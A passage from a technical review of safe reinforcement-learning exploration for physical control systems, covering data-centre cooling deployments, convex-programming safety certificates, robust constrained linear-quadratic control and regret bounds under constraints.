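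The learned controller also performed better than the existing local controllers, which adjust each unit separately. When both aimed for the same temperatures, its average cost was 117, compared with 142 for the local controllers. The local controllers had a lower cost when the incoming water was cool and the server load was low. The learned controller's monetary cost was 6% lower with the same targets, and about 9% lower when it controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly. These figures compare about a day of learned control with a week of local control, and Lazic and colleagues say longer experiments would be needed to measure the savings precisely.

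They describe the exploration and control as safe and show that temperature and pressure stayed close to their targets most of the time. But they don't count constraint violations, so it's unclear how often either exceeded its limit.

### Later systems on live equipment

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that continued to explore while running real equipment. DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tested it for three months at each of two sites, a university and a commercial building. It alternated days with Trane's controller, and used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

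The system could guarantee that it would meet its 59 constraints on actions, but not its 24 constraints on measured quantities such as temperatures. For the second group, it trained several neural networks on the same data and rejected an action if their average prediction plus a multiple of their disagreement exceeded a limit. This resembles the worst-case test of the 2017 method, but disagreement between networks is not a confidence bound, because all of them may make the same mistake, especially where they have little data.

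Luo and colleagues allowed a small amount of constraint violation. Their controller met the constraints on measured quantities most of the time, about as often as Trane's controller did. Both sometimes broke limits that the operators had set too tightly, and the team later corrected those limits. The number of violations therefore depends partly on how well the written limits describe what the operators need.

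Historical data caused the same problem as on the Google server floor. Trane's controller had kept many of its settings constant, so a network could predict well without using the actions at all. Luo and colleagues found this by changing the actions given to the model and checking whether its predictions changed as engineers expected.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoided exploration on the live system by training a controller entirely on historical records from a commercial data centre in China. To make up for the narrow range of those records, they built the room's layout into their model and required its predictions to be consistent when time runs backwards. They also penalised actions that differed from the historical ones. Their result seems to contradict Google's finding that routine data are a poor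 basis for control, but their model contains much more prior structure, and their controller stays close to past behaviour.

The operator first let the researchers control four of the 11 cooling units in a room, then six, and finally all of them. The researchers observed no thermal violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation. In two-week runs, both their controller and the existing one kept the cold aisles below the limit of 25°C.

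Roughly 83 days without breaking the limit is the strongest safety record among these deployments, but it does not rule out occasional violations. If the days were independent, a controller that broke the limit on 3.5% of days would still have a 5% chance of producing the same record. The reported savings of 14 to 21% cover only the energy used by the air-cooling units, relative to the energy used by the servers. The controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves further, which can shift some of the energy use to the chillers.

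Because temperature violations are unacceptable in a production data centre, Zhan and colleagues compared methods on a small test installation with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They lowered the temperature limit to 22°C, ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads, and recorded the share of time steps above the limit. Their own method had no violations. Two other reinforcement-learning methods used little energy but performed poorly on thermal safety. The test measures safety directly, but six hours is too short to reveal rare failures.

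### Moving the exploration into a simulator

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, concludes that algorithms for learned cooling control have advanced faster than the evidence from deploying them. Some recent systems explore only in a digital twin, a simulator calibrated to a particular facility, where even a severe violation causes no damage.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, trained several controllers in this way and discarded those that wasted energy or broke limits. The best one saved 4.09% of the cooling system's energy and kept temperature and humidity within their limits 100% of the time. But they measured both results in the twin, so the compliance figure depends on the twin's accuracy.

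Zhang and colleagues' digital twin matched historical measurements with average errors between 0.5% and 2.9%. Those measurements come from routine operation, which they say covers a narrow range of conditions. The twin's physical equations may help it predict conditions outside that range, but a close match to routine data does not show how accurate it is there. A single calibrated twin gives only one prediction for each action, without the error radius that the 2017 method uses to express this uncertainty.

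*LC-Opt* (2025) provides a similar simulator for the liquid cooling of the Frontier supercomputer and plans to move to real equipment in stages, starting with a small physical test installation. The controller would then run in "shadow mode", receiving live data and computing actions that the operators record but do not carry out. After that, it would control a non-critical part of a facility under supervision. Shadow mode can expose software faults and obviously bad decisions without risk. However, the data still come from the existing controller's actions, so they cannot show how the equipment would respond to different actions.

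## Convex programs that prove safety

SafeBall's local search can't prove that a ball is safe, but a convex program can for some versions of the safety test. Every local optimum of a convex problem is also a global one, so a local search that finds one has solved the problem. Convex programs also have a dual, a second optimisation problem in which every feasible solution gives a bound on the optimal value of the first. If the first problem is to find the worst case over all plausible models, a dual solution with a bound below the safety limit certifies safety, and anyone can check it by arithmetic without trusting the software that found it.

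A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. A semidefinite program may also require that a symmetric matrix, whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns, has no negative eigenvalues. Standard software solves both to global optimality, up to rounding, if they are not too large.

### Choosing where to start

Ahmadi and colleagues build a method of safe learning from such programs. Their basic system has neither actions nor noise:

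x(t+1) = A x(t)

The system could be a plant running under a fixed controller. The learner knows a safety region S, described by linear inequalities h_i · x ≤ b_i, and a set U₀ of models that contains the true model A. It chooses only each trajectory's starting state. After k trajectories, the set U_k of plausible models contains only the members of U₀ that reproduce every observed state exactly.

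The T-step safe set after k trajectories contains every starting state from which all the models in U_k keep the system inside S from step 0 to step T. A new trajectory can only remove models from U_k, so the safe set never shrinks. The safe set grows when the trajectory rules out a model that was making some state unsafe.

The learner always starts from the state in the current safe set that minimises a given objective, such as the energy needed to bring the plant to that state. The choice is greedy because the best sequence of starts depends on results that are not yet available.

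### The one-step test as a linear program

Ahmadi and colleagues give an example with two state variables, both of which must stay between 1 and 3. The matrix A is known to have diagonal entries between 1 and 2 and off-diagonal entries between 0 and 1. The true matrix is [[1, 0], [1, 1]].

From a state x, the next value of the second variable is a₂₁x₁ + a₂₂x₂, which can be as large as x₁ + 2x₂. This must not exceed 3, and x₁ and x₂ are both at least 1, so the only safe start is (1, 1). The system moves from there to (1, 2). This tells the learner that a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1, which leaves only the values 1 and 0 for the first row, and that a₂₁ + a₂₂ = 2, which leaves a line of possible values for the second row.

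To find out which starts have become safe, the learner needs the largest value of a₂₁x₁ + a₂₂x₂ over the remaining models, for every x at once. The expression multiplies unknown entries of A by an unknown x, so it is not linear. Duality removes the products. The learner multiplies each known fact about the second row by a number:

- η times a₂₁ + a₂₂ = 2
- μ₁ times a₂₁ ≤ 1
- μ₂ times −a₂₁ ≤ 0
- μ₃ times a₂₂ ≤ 2
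- μ₄ times −a₂₂ ≤ −1

The multipliers μ must not be negative, since a negative number would reverse the inequality, but η can have either sign. Adding everything up gives

(η + μ₁ − μ₂) a₂₁ + (η + μ₃ − μ₄) a₂₂ ≤ 2η + μ₁ + 2μ₃ − μ₄

If the two brackets equal x₁ and x₂, the left side is the next value of the second variable, and the right side is a bound on it that holds for every remaining model. For the start (2, 1), setting η = 1, μ₁ = 1 and the others to zero gives a bound of 3, so the start is safe. The certificate is 2a₂₁ + a₂₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) + a₂₁ ≤ 2 + 1.

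By strong duality for linear programs, the best bound of this form equals the true worst case, so the test never rejects a safe state. Since x now appears only in linear equations, the learner can search over x and the multipliers together. In the example, the safe set grows from a single point to all states in the region with x₂ ≤ 1.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3. Starting from (2, 1), the second variable becomes 2 + a₂₁. The learner observes 3 and concludes that a₂₁ = 1, which identifies A after two trajectories. A learner restricted to the starts certified at the beginning could only have repeated (1, 1).

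The general program has the same structure. Suppose U₀ consists of the matrices with ⟨V_j, A⟩ ≤ v_j for each j, where ⟨V, A⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and the learner has seen states x_ℓ lead to states y_ℓ. For each inequality h_i · x ≤ b_i of the safety region, the program needs vectors η_ℓ and non-negative numbers μ_j with

x h_iᵀ = Σ x_ℓ η_ℓᵀ + Σ μ_j V_jᵀ

Σ y_ℓ · η_ℓ + Σ μ_j v_j ≤ b_i

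Subject to these conditions and x ∈ S, the learner minimises the cost of x.

U₀ does not have to be convex, because a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Ahmadi and colleagues use this to derive exact one-step programs for matrices with few non-zero entries in unknown places and for matrices of low rank, provided the learner also knows a limit on their size. They do the same for permutation matrices, which only reorder the state variables. There are d! of these for d state variables, but the linear program stays small.

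### Identifying the system or proving it impossible

The one-step algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Check whether only one model is left, by maximising and minimising each entry of A over U_k. If so, stop.
2. Find the cheapest safe start x by linear programming.
3. If x is a linear combination of earlier starts, its outcome is already known. In that case, look for a safe state z that is not such a combination, and start from (1 − ε)x + εz with a small positive ε. This mixture is safe because the safe set is convex.
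4. If no such z exists, stop and report that safe learning is impossible.

Without noise, the learner can compute A = YX⁻¹ after d experiments, where the columns of X are linearly independent starting states and the columns of Y are the states one step later. So d one-step trajectories are enough whenever safe learning is possible. If the true A lies in the interior of U₀, no method can learn it with fewer, even if it ignores safety. The safety condition can therefore make learning impossible, but it doesn't increase the number of experiments needed.

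The proof of impossibility relies on linearity. When the algorithm stops at the fourth step, every safe state is a linear combination of states already tried, so its outcome is already determined. No safe experiment can then rule out another model, and the safe set cannot grow. A different order of experiments does not help because, by induction, every starting state it could use lies in the same final safe set. Longer trajectories do not help either, because one-step experiments started at each state along the way would give the same data.

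Changing the true matrix in the example to [[2, 1], [1, 1]] produces such a case. The system now moves from (1, 1) to (3, 2). This reveals the first row but also requires that 2x₁ + x₂ not exceed 3, so (1, 1) remains the only safe start and the second row stays unknown. The ambiguity is harmless here because (1, 1) is also the only state from which the true system stays safe, and the learner can predict what happens there. The learner has therefore succeeded under the prediction-based definition of learning that Ahmadi and colleagues give at the outset, but not under the algorithm's stricter standard, which requires identifying A exactly.

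The obstacle is more serious if the learner has no limit on how strongly one variable affects another, because it can then never displace the first variable, even if the true effect is tiny. But if U₀ is bounded and the safety region contains a neighbourhood of zero, one-step learning always succeeds, because small enough starts are safe in every direction. This assumes there is no noise, so that a tiny experiment is as informative as a large one.

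In their main numerical test, Ahmadi and colleagues use four state variables between −1 and 1 and assume only that each entry of A lies between −4 and 4. Before any data are collected, a starting state is known to be safe if the absolute values of its coordinates sum to at most 1/4. The cost is −x₁ − x₂. The algorithm identified A in four steps at a total cost of −1.64. Using only the initial safe set would have given a total of about −1, and the lower bound for a learner that knew A from the start is −2.23.

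In a repeat of the test with 100 random matrices and cost functions, the algorithm identified the system in four steps every time. The average cost was −1.22, compared with −0.77 for the initial safe set alone and a lower bound of −3.18. Updating the safe set closed about half the gap to the lower bound in the first example, but less than a fifth of it on average. Part of the remaining gap is probably impossible to close, since the bound assumes that the learner already knows the system.

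The matrix in the first example has a determinant of −212, so some eigenvalue has a magnitude of at least 3.8, and the state can almost quadruple in one step. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2020), an earlier and shorter version of the work, emphasises that the one-step and two-step methods need no stability assumption, unlike the 2017 method.

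### An exact test for two steps

Over two steps, the learner must also bound h_i · A²x, which is quadratic in the entries of A and generally not concave. If U₀ is an ellipsoid, the S-lemma still gives an exact answer. Suppose q_a and q_b are quadratic functions and q_a is negative somewhere. Then q_b ≤ 0 wherever q_a ≤ 0 if and only if some λ ≥ 0 makes λq_a − q_b non-negative everywhere.

Take a single variable with x(t+1) = a x(t), where a lies within 0.2 of 1 and x must not exceed 1. The largest safe positive start is 1/1.2² = 25/36, or about 0.69. The S-lemma gives λ = 25/6, and the certificate is the identity

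1 − (25/36) a² = (125/36)(a − 1.2)² + (25/6)(0.04 − (a − 1)²)

The first term on the right is a square, and the second is non-negative for every plausible a, so the left side, the margin remaining after two steps, is never negative.

A quadratic function of N variables is non-negative everywhere exactly when a certain symmetric matrix with N + 1 rows has no negative eigenvalues. The entries of this matrix depend linearly on x and λ, so the learner can again search over the start and the certificate together, now by semidefinite programming. The matrices have at most d² + 1 rows, which is only 26 for five state variables. The learner uses the observations Ax = y and Ay = y′, which are linear equations in A, to eliminate unknowns. After three steps the expression is cubic and the S-lemma no longer applies. Ahmadi and colleagues do not expect an exact and tractable test for any finite horizon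 longer than two steps.

A two-step trajectory contains two transitions, so d/2 trajectories, rounded up, are enough to learn almost every A. One exception is the identity matrix, for which the second step repeats the first. An unlucky starting point could also make the second transition redundant, so the learner adds a small random displacement to each start. This requires the initial two-step safe set to have nonzero volume.

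In a four-variable test, Ahmadi and colleagues used the same true matrix as before, but A was initially known to within a distance of 1. The learner identified the system in two trajectories at a cost of −0.149. Using only the initial safe set would have cost −0.110, and the lower bound is −0.210. Since the cost is −x₁, the learner's starting x₁ averaged about 0.07. This is far inside the limit of 1 because the system can amplify a disturbance so strongly within two steps.

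### An unlimited horizon

Even when A is known, deciding whether a given starting point keeps the system inside a polyhedral region forever is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no exact algorithm that is fast in all cases. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore compute an inner approximation, a smaller set of starting points that are all provably safe.

If A is known, an ellipsoid E of states x with xᵀQ⁻¹x ≤ 1 can serve as the certificate. It must meet three conditions:

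- E contains the start.
- E lies inside the safety region. If each limit is scaled to h_i · x ≤ 1, this means h_iᵀQh_i ≤ 1.
- A maps E into itself, which means that Q − AQAᵀ has no negative eigenvalues.

A state that starts in E then never leaves it, and all three conditions fit into a semidefinite program.

Requiring the same ellipsoid for every plausible model would be too strict. In one of the paper's examples, A has 1/2 in both diagonal positions and two non-negative entries elsewhere that add up to 0.9. (The paper prints 9/5, but that would include unstable matrices, and a later example with the same set fits only 0.9.) Each of these matrices has a spectral radius of at most 0.95, but multiplying [[0.5, 0.9], [0, 0.5]] by [[0.5, 0], [0.9, 0.5]] gives a matrix with a spectral radius of 1.26. If both factors mapped the same ellipsoid into itself, their product would too, which is impossible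 for a matrix with a spectral radius above 1. The actual system never alternates between models, so the lack of a shared ellipsoid is no reason to call it unsafe.

Ahmadi and colleagues solve the problem by making Q a polynomial function of the entries of A, which gives each model its own ellipsoid. A starting state is safe if it lies in all of these ellipsoids. To prove the conditions for every plausible model at once, they look for identities like the one for a single variable, in which each term is a sum of squares or a sum of squares times a quantity known to be non-negative. For a fixed polynomial degree, this search is a semidefinite program. In the example, degree 2 gave no solution, but degree 4 gave a safe set not much smaller than an outer limit, which they computed by following a sample of the models for ten steps.

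If U_k is closed and bounded and contains only Schur stable models, a high enough degree always gives a safe set with positive volume, but the theorem does not specify that degree. The stability condition is nearly necessary, because if the safety region is bounded and even one plausible model has spectral radius above 1, the safe set has zero volume. The learner must therefore know in advance that every plausible model is stable, whereas the 2017 method assumes stability only of the true system.

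One trajectory from a random start in the safe set is then enough to identify almost any A. Its first d states are linearly independent except in special cases, and together with the next state they determine A. Later states add no information when there is no noise.

One test compares the three horizons on a system with two state variables and a cost of 3 − x₁ per start. Ahmadi and colleagues repeated it with 100 random systems and cost directions.

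| Horizon | Trajectories needed | Cost in the first test | Average cost over 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 2 | 3.15 | 3.53 |
| Two steps | 1 | 1.93 | 1.95 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.01 | 2.02 |

The one-step learner's cost includes the constant of 3 twice, which explains most of the difference. Extending the guarantee from two steps to an unlimited horizon raised the cost by only about 4%.

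The computation may become impractical for larger systems. At degree 4, the largest matrices in a standard formulation have 45 rows for two state variables and 2,106 for five, and the program contains one such matrix for every inequality that describes U₀. All the unlimited-horizon examples in the paper have two state variables.

### How much the exactness is worth

The 2020 paper says the 2017 method computes inner approximations of the safe region. This is true of the loose closed-form bound that Lu and colleagues abandoned, but not of the local search they used, which treats unsafe points as safe when it errs. The later paper corrects the description.

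Convex programming makes the safety test exact in fewer cases than this contrast suggests. For a single step, the Cauchy–Schwarz formula already gives the exact worst case over a ball of models. The linear program extends this to sets of other shapes and makes full use of noise-free data. Two steps is the only horizon at which an exact test replaces a search that could fail. Ahmadi and colleagues have no exact test for the 20-step trajectories in the cooling simulation, and their unlimited-horizon certificate applies only to systems without free actions.

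The method is also hard to use on a server floor because it requires choosing the starting state, and operators cannot easily set every temperature before an experiment. A one-step guarantee protects the equipment only if someone can stop the system after that step, because a state within the limit can make a violation at the next step unavoidable, as in the example of the delayed valve.

Liu and Khosravi similarly object that one framework of this kind depends on stopping and resetting the system between short runs, and that its formal guarantees cover only a few steps. The need for resets is a serious drawback for working equipment. The exact tests do cover only a few steps, but the objection overlooks the unlimited-horizon certificates.

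For a system the size of the cooling unit, with five state variables and two actions, seven noise-free experiments are enough, while the 2017 simulation used 20,000 samples. The difference is mostly due to noise, since ordinary least squares would also need only seven independent observations without it.

### Adding noise, nonlinear terms and actions

The one-step linear program remains exact under bounded noise. If each measured coordinate may be wrong by up to w, each observation gives a pair of inequalities instead of an equation, and the program has a non-negative multiplier for each inequality. In the two-variable example, the observation (1, 2) would show only that a₂₁ + a₂₂ is at most 2 + w, and the furthest certified start with x₂ = 1 would move back from (2, 1) to (2 − w, 1).

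Disturbances are more damaging because they move the system itself. From (1, 1), the first variable can stay at exactly 1, its lower limit, so any disturbance could push it below that limit. No starting point is then safe, so learning cannot begin.

Ahmadi and colleagues give exact one-step safe sets for bounded measurement errors, bounded disturbances or both. For an unlimited horizon, they can include measurement errors but not disturbances, and for two steps they leave both cases open. The theorems on the number of trajectories do not extend to noisy data, because such data rarely reduce the set of models to a single matrix. The results also do not cover Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. In that case, a learner could use a confidence ellipsoid from least squares as U₀, because the S-lemma applies to any ellipsoid. The two-step test would then be exact for the average state, and its guarantee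 would hold with probability 1 − α.

The method can also allow for a nonlinear term of limited size, which turns the one-step test into a second-order cone program, a type of convex program between linear and semidefinite programs in generality. In a test with four state variables, the certified region after 30 safe starts was close to the one obtained when the linear part is known. Ahmadi and colleagues then fitted a quadratic model to the first eight observations. The typical prediction error was 0.085 when they forced the model to respect the prior knowledge and 0.257 when they did not.

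For an infinite horizon, they bounded the nonlinear term by γ times the state's length and used the same models as in the alternating example. The program certified a region at γ = 0.02 and γ = 0.04, but not at γ = 0.06. That failure was correct, because the slowest plausible model has a spectral radius of 0.95, and adding 0.06 can make the system unstable.

The extension to actions matters most for comparison with Lu and colleagues. For one step, the learner chooses the starting state and the action together, and a linear program again gives the exact safe set. If learning is possible, it takes at most d + d′ experiments, where d′ is the number of actions. The guarantee still covers only one step, so the learner needs a reset after every action.

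Ahmadi and colleagues leave longer horizons with actions to future work, but the two-step argument also works when the actions are fixed in advance. The average state after two steps is A²x(0) + AB u(0) + B u(1). This is quadratic in the unknown entries of A and B and linear in the actions, so the S-lemma gives an exact test for any pair of actions. The matrices in this test would have 36 rows for the cooling unit. Because the average of two safe sequences is also safe, testing the 16 corner sequences of a box of actions would certify every two-step sequence inside it. This proof would replace SafeBall's local search, but it would cover only the first minute of a ten-minute trajectory.

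## Exploration during continuous operation

Most working equipment cannot return to a chosen starting state every few minutes. A server room keeps running, and each experiment begins in whatever state the previous one left. The constraints must then hold indefinitely, so every action must leave a safe way to continue. The first action in the delayed-valve example did not. An advantage of continuous operation is that a controller can use measurements of the state to correct for disturbances and model errors as they appear, whereas the 2017 method draws its actions without using the state.

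### How feedback makes room for exploration

The one-variable example, x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 0.2 u(t) + noise with the limit x ≤ 1, shows how much feedback can help. Gaussian noise would eventually exceed any limit, so suppose that each disturbance lies within ±0.15, three of the earlier standard deviations. Without feedback, disturbances can accumulate to 0.15 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.75, leaving a margin of 0.25 that random actions of up to 0.25 can use up.

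If the controller applies u = −2x plus a random term, the coefficient of x falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the disturbances accumulate to only 0.25, and the random term can be as large as 2.25. If the hardware permits such large actions, the data also become more informative. With uniform disturbances and random terms, the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance rises from 0.021 to 0.073, so the learner needs less than a third of the data for the same error radius.

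The random term is needed to estimate the two coefficients separately. Without it, the controller would apply exactly u = −2x, so the action would be a fixed multiple of the state and the data would determine only the combination 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

Feedback matters even more when the model is uncertain. Suppose each coefficient may be wrong by 0.05. Without feedback, a coefficient of 0.85 lets the disturbances alone push the state to 0.15/0.15 = 1, which is the limit, so no exploration is safe. With u = −2x, a random term of up to 2 is safe under every plausible model.

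### Designing the responses

In *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Tu and colleagues (2019) compute a controller by convex programming. They add bounded random noise to its actions and require the constraints to hold at all times, for every sequence of disturbances no larger than a known bound w̄.

Searching directly for a feedback matrix K is difficult because the state depends on powers of A + BK, which makes the constraints non-convex in K. Dean and colleagues use a framework called system-level synthesis, in which the unknowns are the responses of the whole loop. Φx(k) is the effect on the current state of a disturbance that entered k steps ago, and Φu(k) is its effect on the current action:

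x(t) = Σ Φx(k) w(t−k), u(t) = Σ Φu(k) w(t−k), with k starting at 1

The starting state counts as one more disturbance. The responses must agree with the dynamics:

Φx(1) = I, Φx(k+1) = A Φx(k) + B Φu(k)

These equations are linear in the responses, and any stable responses that satisfy the equations can be produced by some controller. In the one-variable example, the controller u = −2x gives state responses of 1, 0.4, 0.16, … and action responses of −2, −0.8, −0.32, ….

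The worst case also has a simple form. For a constraint h · x ≤ s and a system that starts at rest, the constraint holds for all disturbances exactly when

w̄ Σ ‖hᵀΦx(k)‖₁ ≤ s

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. This condition is convex in the responses, as are the limits on the actions and the expected quadratic cost.

The responses are infinitely long, so Dean and colleagues optimise only the first L steps and treat the rest as additional model error. This gives a semidefinite program, and any solution certifies safety over an unlimited horizon. The method requires neither SafeBall's local search nor a safe set of states computed beforehand.

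### Tightening the constraints for model error

The program uses the estimates Â and B̂. On the true system, the model error feeds back through the loop, so the controller still produces the responses it was designed for, but to altered disturbances. Let g be a bound on the gain of this feedback, the factor by which it can multiply the largest disturbance. If g is below 1 and the system starts at rest, the altered disturbances are at most w̄/(1 − g). The program uses this larger bound in place of w̄ in every constraint.

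Model-predictive controllers often treat the model error as an extra disturbance and bound it using the largest permitted state and action. In Dean and colleagues' numerical example, this would add a disturbance of up to 1.2 to a real one of 0.1. This approach would also make the controller more cautious when the limits on state and action are wider. Their bound does not depend on those limits, though it gets worse when the system starts far from rest.

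The printed bound on g can be too small by a factor of 2. In the one-variable example with u = −2x and errors of 0.05, the error in A contributes up to 0.083 and the error in B up to 0.167. Dean and colleagues' formula uses only the larger contribution, but the two can add up to 0.25. If the true coefficients are 0.85 and 0.15, the disturbances accumulate to 2.22w̄, which is exactly the value the correct g gives. The printed g gives 2.00w̄, so a controller certified with it could break the limit. Using the sum restores the guarantee and keeps the program convex.

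The corrected bound is still conservative. For the same errors, it allows a random term of up to 1.2, although the exact limit is 2. It assumes that actions have their weakest plausible effect when they correct the state and their strongest when they disturb it.

### Starting and learning

The operators must supply initial estimates of A and B with error bounds small enough for the program to have a solution. The program finds a stabilising controller, so the operators do not need to know one beforehand.

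The learner then fits A and B by least squares to a single uninterrupted trajectory. If η̄ bounds the injected noise, the error after n steps is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(w̄ C/η̄) √((d + d′)/n)

apart from logarithmic factors. C describes how strongly the controller reacts to disturbances. Doubling the injected noise halves this bound but uses up more of the safety margin. Like other finite-sample bounds that depend on the unknown system, it cannot serve as a computed error radius.

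Dean and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator, a system like a cart with a position and a speed:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + 0.1 x₂(t) + noise, x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t) + noise

Its spectral radius is 1, so the 2017 method does not apply. Both state variables had to stay between −8 and 8, and the action between −4 and 4. The disturbances were at most 0.1, and the initial errors in A and B were 0.1 each, measured by the largest absolute row sum.

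The learner injected noise of up to 0.5. The example trajectories stayed within the limits, and the estimation errors fell over time in 400 trials. The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment because it assumes, for simplicity, that the injected noise is no larger than the disturbances. With model errors of only 0.001 and no injected noise, the controller could start from more extreme states. The program permitted larger injected noise when the state limits were looser or the model was more accurate.

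Guaranteeing good performance required a more accurate model than exploring did. The conditions for the guarantee had no solution at model errors of 0.05 or more, but at errors of 0.03 or less the tighter constraints barely increased the cost.

### A starting radius from crude constants

An operator may know a safe action but have no estimate of A and B. Hutchinson and colleagues show how much random exploration is safe in that case. They measure actions relative to the safe one, so u = 0 is safe. They also assume that under u = 0 each constraint holds with slack m at every step with the required probability.

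Two numbers, κ and ρ, describe stability. The matrix A must have the form P L P⁻¹, where L has norm at most ρ < 1, and P and P⁻¹ both have norm at most κ. Then ‖Aᵏ‖ ≤ κ²ρᵏ, so κ² bounds the transient response and 1 − ρ is the decay rate.

Let S be an upper bound on the norm of [A B]. If every action has length at most c, an action from k steps earlier moves the state by at most κ²ρᵏ⁻¹Sc. Adding up all past actions gives at most κ²Sc/(1 − ρ). For a constraint vector of length D on the state, the constrained quantity moves by at most D times this amount, so the actions are safe if

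c ≤ (1 − ρ) m / (D κ² S)

The argument requires no data and covers every sequence of actions of this size. If a constraint also includes the action, the action's direct effect reduces the slack a little further. Hutchinson and colleagues give the formula with S in a lemma and with S² in the full theorem. The derivation needs only one factor of S, and the S² version gives a smaller radius because they take S to be at least 1.

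In the one-variable example, requiring 99.9% safety at each step leaves a slack of 0.74. With ρ = 0.8 and κ = D = S = 1, the formula permits actions up to about 0.15, while a learner given the true model could use actions up to 0.74. The formula's limit is about five times smaller because S = 1 allows for an action coefficient of 1, while the true coefficient is 0.2.

The loss is larger when the variables interact. For the delayed-valve system, ρ = 1/2 requires κ² to be at least 4.2, and the formula then permits actions of at most 0.11m, while the exact limit is 0.5m.

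A ball of this radius could serve as the small initial ball that the 2017 procedure assumes. In the one-variable example, about 50 samples from a ball of radius 0.15 are enough for the worst-case test to begin certifying actions on its own. For the simulated cooling unit, whose spectral radius is 0.90, the formula could permit at most a tenth of the slack, and less if κ or S is above 1.

### The cost of safety

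Liu and Khosravi point out that the 2017 method aims to identify the system safely, but not to optimise control performance at the same time. During continuous operation, the equipment has to do useful work while the controller learns. Regret measures the performance lost to learning as the controller's total cost over T steps minus that of the best policy in a comparison class, chosen with full knowledge of the model and subject to the same constraints. The average extra cost per step tends to zero if regret grows more slowly than T, but may not if regret grows linearly.

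Exploring first and then using a fixed controller gives regret proportional to T^(2/3) over T steps. Exploring for N steps adds regret proportional to N and leaves a model error proportional to 1/√N. Dean and colleagues bound the subsequent regret per step by an amount roughly proportional to this error, so the total is about N + T/√N. Choosing N proportional to T^(2/3) minimises this total and gives the T^(2/3) rate.

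Without constraints, a small error e changes the cost by only about e², because the cost is flat near its minimum. The total is then about N + T/N, which gives regret of order √T. Constraints can remove this advantage and raise regret to order T^(2/3), because a margin proportional to e pushes the controller away from its best operating point. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

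*Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) achieves T^(2/3) regret while updating the controller during operation. The regret is measured against the best safe linear policy, in which the action is a fixed matrix times the state. The learner starts with a bounded set of models that contains the true one, and with one controller that stabilises them all. The disturbances are bounded but must vary enough in every direction to help identify the model. The theory mostly assumes that the system starts at or near equilibrium, like a drone holding its position in the wind rather than flying there from a distance.

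Li and colleagues use policies that choose each action as a weighted sum of recent disturbances, which makes the safety constraints linear in the weights. But switching between two policies can be unsafe even if each is safe alone, because the state still carries the effects of the earlier policy. The same problem arose when the learner switched between two safe balls of actions. Li and colleagues therefore limit how much the weights can change at each step and tighten the constraints to allow for the change.

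Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, achieve √T regret for systems with one state variable and one action. They require the expected next state, given the current state and action, to stay within limits. For bounded noise, this is equivalent to a strict limit on the state. The requirement also works for unbounded noise, which would eventually break any strict limit.

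They compare their learner with the best truncated linear controller, which applies u = −Kx unless this would take the expected next state past a limit. In that case, it applies the action that takes the expected next state exactly to the limit. Truncated linear controllers include every safe linear controller, so the best of them is a harder standard than the one Li and colleagues use. With unbounded noise, the only safe linear controller is the one that cancels the state completely, which is u = −4x in the one-variable example.

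Truncation can also speed up learning. Suppose K = 1 in the one-variable example and the expected next state must not exceed 0.3. The controller applies u = −x below x = 0.5 and u = 1.5 − 4x above it. The action is no longer a fixed multiple of the state, so the learner can estimate the two coefficients separately without injecting noise. Schiffer and Janson prove that the constraints are either tight enough to speed up learning in this way or loose enough that the problem is almost unconstrained. No method can improve on √T in general, because the unconstrained problem is the special case with very loose limits. Hutchinson and colleagues say it is unclear whether the approach extends to more variables.

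### Scaling an optimistic policy back

Hutchinson and colleagues prove √T regret for any number of variables, with Gaussian noise. They require each constraint to hold with probability at least 1 − p at every step, which is weaker than requiring safety over a whole trajectory. With p = 0.001 and 30-second steps, this requirement permits an average of about three violations a day. Making p proportional to 1/T would limit the total number of violations, but the constant in their regret bound grows as p shrinks, so the bound would then grow faster than √T.

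They describe a policy by the covariance Σ of the state and action that it produces in the long run. If the average is zero, a constraint h · z ≤ s on the combined state and action z holds with probability 1 − p exactly when

hᵀ Σ h ≤ s²/q²

where q is the matching quantile of the normal distribution. The condition is linear in Σ. In the one-variable example, p = 0.001 gives a limit of 0.105 on the variance of the state, which is 0.0069 when the controller does nothing.

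After an initial period of small random actions, the learner goes through the following steps whenever it has enough new data:

1. Estimate A and B.
2. Find the cheapest covariance that satisfies the constraints and is consistent with the estimate, allowing for its error. This policy is optimistic because it gives the model the benefit of the doubt.
3. Estimate the covariance under zero action, which is known to be safe.
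4. Mix the two covariances, giving the optimistic one the largest weight φ for which the constraints hold even after adding a margin for model error.

Suppose the optimistic policy has a state variance of 0.105 and needs a margin of 0.05, while the zero action has a variance of 0.007 and needs a margin of 0.01. The largest weight φ on the optimistic policy that satisfies 0.155φ + 0.017(1 − φ) ≤ 0.105 is 0.64. If both margins are ten times smaller, φ rises to 0.95. The learner therefore gives up performance only in proportion to its uncertainty, and gives up more when the zero action has little slack.

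The new covariance determines both a feedback matrix and the variance of any random term in the action. The learner moves towards the new covariance by a fraction of order 1/√T per step, because a sudden change could push the actual covariance away from the calculated one.

The √T rate gives little information about practical running times. With the theorem's constants, the initial exploration would take billions of steps even in the one-variable example. The body of the paper reports no experiments, so the result establishes how regret grows but does not show that the algorithm is practical.

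### Planning with a safe ending

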